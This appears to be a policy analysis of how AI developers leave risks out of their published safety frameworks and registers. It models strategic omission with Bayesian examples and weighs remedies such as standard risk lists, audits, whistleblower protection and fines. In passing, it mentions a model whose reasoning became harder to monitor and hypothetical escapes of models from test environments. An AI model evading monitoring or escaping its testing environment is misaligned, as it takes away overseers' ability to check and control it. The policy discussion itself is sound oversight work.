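Aviation regulators can also work with known failure rates. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The estimate didn't prevent the Ethiopian Airlines crash, but investigators could later use it to judge the FAA's decision. Any such estimate for loss of control over an AI system would be mostly guesswork.

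The platforms are a closer comparison for harms that happen often. A regulator can test thousands of a chatbot's answers, much as the Commission had someone buy chargers from Temu, and compare the results with the developer's own assessment, but nobody can check the risk of a rare catastrophe this way.

The ministry was BAE's only customer for the Nimrod safety case, and because it was paying for the work, it could have demanded every page. None of ChatGPT's more than one billion users has that power. The EU's AI Office comes closest, since it sees unredacted frameworks. But the Nimrod is a discouraging precedent, because the ministry and its adviser had access to BAE's reports and still missed what was in them.

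AI developers also change their products much faster. The 737 MAX programme took more than five years, and Boeing's paperwork still fell behind after a redesign. A developer that updates its models every few weeks has far more chances to let an assessment go out of date.

However badly the FAA examined MCAS, no airline could fly passengers on the MAX until the agency had certified it, and the agency could ground the aircraft afterwards. SB 53, by contrast, does not require any official to approve an AI model before the public can use it.

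## How omissions are detected and what makes them harder

Investigators used internal records to show that BAE and Boeing had concealed facts. People who judge an AI developer's register usually have only the public text. A missing entry alone is weak evidence of motive, because honest companies leave risks out too.

### What a missing entry proves

In an invented example, 100 developers each decide whether to list the same risk. Thirty decide strategically, based on how much an entry would hurt them, and the other 70 decide honestly, based on how much they think the risk matters. Twenty-four of the strategic developers and 28 of the honest ones leave it out. The other six strategic developers list it, perhaps because all their rivals do.

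So 24 strategic developers and 28 honest ones have no entry. If a reader knows only that the entry is missing, the probability that the developer is strategic is 24 out of 52, or 46%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

The missing entry raises the probability from 30% to 46%, so an honest omission is still slightly more likely.

The reader then learns that the developer warned investors about the same risk. Suppose 60% of the 24 strategic developers did this, but only 20% of the 28 honest ones. That leaves an average of 14.4 strategic developers and 5.6 honest ones, so the probability that the developer is strategic rises to 14.4 out of 20, or 72%. Any other evidence that is three times as likely from a strategic developer as from an honest one would have the same effect.

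That factor of three is the least certain number in the example. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about almost everything, so honest developers may give the warning nearly as often as strategic ones. Each row of the table starts again from 46%.

| What the reader finds next | Likelihood under strategy compared with honesty | Probability that the omission is strategic |
|---|---|---|
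| A warning to investors, as in the example | 3 times | 72% |
| A warning to investors, when nearly every company gives one | 1.2 times | 51% |
| No warning to investors, using the example's figures | Half | 30% |
| An internal memo weighing what an entry would cost | 50 times | 98% |

The starting assumption matters as much as the evidence. A reader who began at 10% would reach 40% after seeing the missing entry and the warning, while one who began at 60% would reach 90%. Both would have reasoned correctly, which helps explain why a company's critics and defenders can read the same documents and disagree about its motives.

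Readers can also count the same evidence twice. If a chief executive repeats in an interview what the lawyers wrote in the prospectus, the interview adds almost no new evidence. A reader who treated it as a second independent warning would multiply by three again and reach 89%.

### What outsiders can learn from public documents

The easiest way to detect an omission is to compare a company's documents with one another, such as its prospectus and its safety framework. The comparison can show that the company knew of a risk, but not why it left the risk out. The dates also matter, because a prospectus from this October can't establish what a company knew when it wrote its framework last year.

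Researchers can also compare many companies against one standard. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* collected passages from the frameworks, model cards and other documents of more than a dozen companies, and matched them to the safety measures in the Code's third draft. Readers can use such a collection to find measures that a company has published nothing about. A matching passage shows only that the company wrote about the subject.

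Comparing versions of a framework reveals deleted risks and softened promises and shows when they changed, but it can't reveal a risk that no version included. If a promise disappears shortly before a launch that would have tested it, suspicion is reasonable. However, developers also learn most about their thresholds when a model is close to reaching them, so honest revisions will cluster around launches too.

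After an incident, investigators can check whether the register in force at the time listed the danger. Hindsight can bias this check, because a break-in looks far more predictable once it has happened. A fairer test would give reviewers only the evidence from before the incident and ask which risks they would have listed. That won't work for an attack as famous as the one on Hugging Face, but it could for the many smaller ones. Checking after incidents is also more likely to reveal omissions of sudden harms than of slow ones such as emotional dependence, which may never produce a single event that prompts anyone to check the register.

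Expert rankings can reveal omissions that the whole industry shares, as when Saeri and colleagues found that almost no company acknowledged concentration of power. A published ranking also makes it harder for a developer to call a risk unforeseeable. But rankings help less in deciding how long a register should be. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A developer that listed every risk above that level would list three-quarters of them.

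Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it without managing it. They emailed 173 of the companies they had studied to invite corrections and extra documents, and 16 responded. The lack of response from the other 157 doesn't validate the findings about them, but they did have a chance to point out work the researchers had missed.

### What internal records add

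Emails, minutes and memos are the best evidence of motive because they can show what people expected to happen if they disclosed a risk, as Google's memo about its social network and Boeing's minutes about MCAS did. Such records usually emerge through a court case or an official inquiry after serious harm has occurred, so they rarely reveal an omission in time to prevent the harm.

Evidence from inside a company can mislead. An employee's angry message may reflect one person's opinion, and a whistleblower may have seen only part of a decision. The lack of a memo proves little, particularly if the company's lawyers have told staff to be careful what they write down. A regulator that can demand documents can avoid some of these problems by asking for the whole file, but it has to know which decision to ask about.

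Most remedies for omission try to make companies produce this kind of evidence earlier, or make motive matter less.

### A standard list written by outsiders

If a regulator or standards body writes the list of risks, a developer has to respond to every item, and readers can see any blanks. Saeri and colleagues recommend a standard set of AI risks for all companies, plus others that depend on the company's industry and its role in making or using AI. In their example, a hospital that uses an image-recognition model to diagnose skin cancer could harm patients if the model is less accurate on darker skin, while a retailer that uses the same model to check returned goods could lose money to fraudsters who exploit its weaknesses.

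The most encouraging evidence comes from climate reporting. When the UK required listed companies to report their emissions in annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to a 2021 study that Saeri and colleagues cite. But readers can compare an emissions figure with last year's or a competitor's, and they can't easily do that with a risk register's entry about loss of control, which is mostly words. A standard list of AI risks would probably change behaviour less than emissions reporting did unless it also required standard tests.

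A related EU duty starts on 2 December 2027, when certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. Uuk reports that they will have to use a Commission template and send the results to regulators. The template is still a draft, and it applies to these organisations, not to the developers that write frontier frameworks.

A list of risks can quickly go out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against a closed list, but a much weaker one against the EU's Code, which combines a minimum list with a duty to search for other risks.

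Outsiders can also leave risks out, as the EU did when it removed discrimination from the Code's mandatory list. But the Commission had published the drafts, so legislators saw the change and objected in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) before the text was final. A company's omissions are harder to catch this early because outsiders rarely see its drafts.

### A duty to give reasons for exclusions

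A developer that has to explain each exclusion commits itself to a reason before it knows whether the risk will cause harm, and others can then check that reason. For example, a company that excludes emotional reliance and claims that nobody can measure it would have trouble explaining why its own system cards report test results for it.

Illinois has enacted part of this remedy. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish a framework from 2028 and justify any material change to it within 30 days. They must also describe and justify redactions, as far as secrecy allows. But they don't have to explain why they never included a risk, though they may have to explain deleting one later. This gives a company writing its first framework a reason to keep it short.

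Amnesty International's *Open Letter* welcomed the decision by the EU's Parliament and Council to keep public registration for providers that judge their own systems not to be high-risk. However, those providers no longer have to summarise the reasons for that judgement in the register.

A developer could satisfy a loosely worded duty to give reasons by writing "outside the scope of this framework." A useful explanation would include the criterion that the risk failed, the evidence, and what would change the company's mind. For instance, a developer might exclude emotional reliance because its latest study of 50,000 users found 12 cases of serious harm, and promise to add an entry if a later study found 50. Readers could then dispute that threshold and hold the company to it.

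Someone also has to read the reasons developers give for omitting risks. US companies made their investor warnings more specific after the SEC questioned an industry leader or several of their peers. This suggests that a regulator could improve many companies' explanations by challenging a few.

### A public taxonomy of judgement calls

Martino Lena thinks regulators should examine the choices behind a risk register as well as the risks it lists. In November 2026 she proposed that the EU's AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life cycle at which developers have to make value judgements. For each step, a provider would disclose what it decided and the principles it applied. The Office would compare the answers across providers, look for outliers and challenge choices it found weak, but it wouldn't prescribe the answers.

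She gives three examples of such choices:

- When Astra refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, which assumes that the model could have done the task. OpenAI preferred to risk overestimating the danger.
- OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and treated its alignment as the main safeguard.
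- Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, its chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators.

Martino Lena accepts that all three decisions may be defensible, but she objects that developers can present them as technical details, or not present them as decisions at all. The same is true of many choices that determine which risks a register includes. For instance, whether a risk counts as "net new" depends on whether the company compares its model with the tools of 2021 or with a competitor's latest product. Under a taxonomy, the company would have to disclose that comparison as a choice.

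No regulator has tried this, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. Martino Lena points out that the Office could begin at once, because all her examples come from public documents. Relying on public documents is also a weakness, since the most serious omissions may involve choices that none of them mention. The Office would need to add steps as it learned of them from incidents, investigations and staff. Providers would still write their own answers, and they could fill in the form with empty phrases such as "acceptable levels".

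### Independent audit

An auditor with access to internal files can find omissions that a reader of the published framework can't. Illinois is the first US state to require an independent audit of large frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). DWT, another law firm, writes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Illinois law otherwise closely follows those of California and New York.

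The annual audits will start in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly barred the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer from tying payment to the result. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. It must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

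The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on the whole industry. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers for the cost of running the law, so such a fee wouldn't be a big change.

The audit's scope is a bigger problem for detecting omissions. The auditor checks compliance with the law, which covers only catastrophic risk and lets developers set their own thresholds, so a company could pass every year without mentioning mental health. The audit should be better at finding half-truths, because the part of the law it covers also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that a company had published four good test results and hidden a bad one would have grounds to report it.

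Earlier cases suggest that having an auditor matters less than what the auditor does. QinetiQ supported the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. The European Commission learned a good deal about Temu by having someone buy chargers and toys from it. The equivalent for an AI model is to test it, including for risks the developer hasn't listed.

The EU's Code already requires providers to assign responsibility for risk assurance inside the company and to give those staff enough money, information and computing power, as a report for the European Commission explains. Internal assurance may catch honest mistakes, but those staff work for the company that a new entry in the risk register would burden.

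Pressure for outside checks grew in late 2026:

- In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
- Hungary proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers.
- In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, concluded that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI and enough information about serious incidents.

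An open letter to EU leaders that November addressed the problem most directly. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote it with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. By Uuk's account, they argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as those about computing use and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary, and they support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

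Verification of this kind would expose false statements more reliably than omissions. Officials can rerun a test that a provider has reported, but they have no declaration to check when the provider leaves out a risk. They would have to test for unlisted risks themselves, using the same staff and equipment. The Commission's existing power to run its own evaluations may allow this.

### Protection for whistleblowers

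Employees may know which risks a company discussed and why it dropped them, so they can supply evidence of motive that an auditor might miss. But they have a lot to lose by speaking out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained publicly that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

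Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissal was retaliation, but the uncertainty alone could discourage her former colleagues from speaking up.

US law protects few of the people who might report a strategic omission. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Most state laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but leaving a risk out of a framework is often legal. Sayidali and colleagues write that California's SB 53 protects warnings about a danger only if the danger reaches the law's catastrophic threshold. The Illinois General Assembly defined a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety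 incidents. A lawyer who deleted an entry from the draft, or a product engineer who saw a bad test result, might not qualify. California's law has a similar weakness because late amendments narrowed who is eligible, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

Illinois will also require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process. This could help when an omission is an oversight, but it is less useful when the managers who receive the report chose to make the omission.

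Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would do more by protecting employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or to national security, even if nobody has broken the law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. Both were still proposals in August 2026.

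Under Grassley's bill, an employee could safely tell a government body that the test environment for a dangerous model was insecure, before the model escaped. The bill would probably give less protection to someone reporting that a company had dropped discrimination from its risk register to save money, because that danger may not be specific enough.

Companies can fairly worry about employees who disclose trade secrets, or instructions for making a weapon, while claiming to warn the public. A law can address much of this by giving the strongest protection to reports made to regulators who can keep them confidential. The harder problem is that protection comes after retaliation. An employee may win a case years later and still have lost a career in a small industry, so legal protection will encourage only some people to speak.

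### Mandatory revision after incidents

If developers must revise the register after an incident, they can no longer excuse omitting that risk by calling it hypothetical. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) already requires signatories to reassess their frameworks after some incidents. In its safety chapter, signatories also accept that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, so an escape during testing should count. The Commission has used this approach with OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how they changed their risk assessments after the summer's break-ins.

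Illinois law leaves more to the developer, because it requires a framework to describe any criteria that trigger an update but lets the company choose them. It also defines critical safety incidents in the same narrow terms as California. A developer could suffer another break-in like the one at Hugging Face and have no clear duty under Illinois law to report it or add anything to its framework.

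Revision also achieves little if nobody checks what changed, as the Commission's preliminary finding about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms suggests. A better rule would require the developer to state what it assumed before the incident, why that assumption was wrong and which safeguard it changed.

A register updated only after incidents can list only risks that have already caused one. It also gives a company a reason not to look closely at its own logs, because each incident it finds creates work. Regulators could reduce both problems by requiring every developer to respond to serious incidents at any developer, and by including near misses. They could also act on a model's capabilities before it causes harm. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced in June that would require developers to report dangerous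 capabilities.

### Liability for omission

Legislators could fine companies for omitting risks. In the earlier invented example, a company expected to lose $20.05 million by listing a risk and $10 million by omitting it, so an expected penalty of more than $10.05 million would make listing the risk less expensive than omitting it. The fine has to be much larger than that because regulators won't discover every omission.

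| Share of omissions that regulators find and prove | Fine needed to make listing cheaper |
|---|---|
| All | More than $10.05 million |
| 1 in 4 | More than $40.2 million |
| 1 in 20 | More than $201 million |

The highest penalty in Illinois, $3 million for a repeat violation, would be too small even if regulators caught every omission. The law also doesn't penalise omission as such. Its ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

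Anthropic's prospectus warned shareholders about risks that its 2025 framework left out. This is some evidence that liability under investor law leads developers to disclose more risks, but the prospectus was also more than a year newer, which may explain the difference.

A penalty that depends on motive would often punish the wrong company. If a regulator fined every developer whose omission had a 72% probability of being strategic, as in the Bayesian example, 28 out of every 100 fines would go to companies that had omitted the risk in good faith. A regulator that insisted on near-certainty would need internal records and bring very few cases.

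The better approach is to penalise failure to assess a foreseeable risk, whatever the reason, as the Commission did with Temu. A company could defend itself by producing a reasoned decision it had made before the harm occurred. This would protect an honest developer that considered the risk carefully and got it wrong. But courts would still have to decide what was foreseeable, and developers who were unsure would be tempted to list everything.

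### Boilerplate, longer lists and penalties for candour

If every developer responded to these rules by mentioning every risk in general terms, registers would become less informative. Investor filings already have this problem, since few companies that mention AI risk give substantial detail. General warnings would also make strategic omissions harder to identify. In the Bayesian example, a warning to investors was useful evidence because strategic developers gave it three times as often as honest ones. If all of them gave it, the probability would stay at 46%.

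A longer list can also spread the same work more thinly. A safety team with 1,000 hours for testing could spend 200 hours on each of five risks, or 40 hours on each of 25. Forty hours might be plenty for a risk with a good automated test but useless for testing biological weapons risks. Regulators could let developers divide a long list into risks that can stop a release and risks that need only a periodic check. Each entry would have to name the test, the latest result and the person responsible, which would make empty entries easy to spot.

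The companies that disclose the most may also attract the most criticism, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its published promise to pause. Incident counts can be even more unfair to them. Suppose one developer has 50 incidents in a year and finds 40 by searching its logs carefully, while another has 100 incidents, barely looks and finds ten. If both publish what they found, the safer company appears four times as dangerous, and its managers may well decide to search less next year.

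GovAI's suggested safe harbours for early and candid reports would help, though a company could abuse them by reporting incidents quickly without fixing the problems. Regulators could also send in auditors instead of relying on the companies' own searches. An auditor who thoroughly examined a random tenth of each developer's logs would expect to find about five incidents at the careful company and ten at the careless one.
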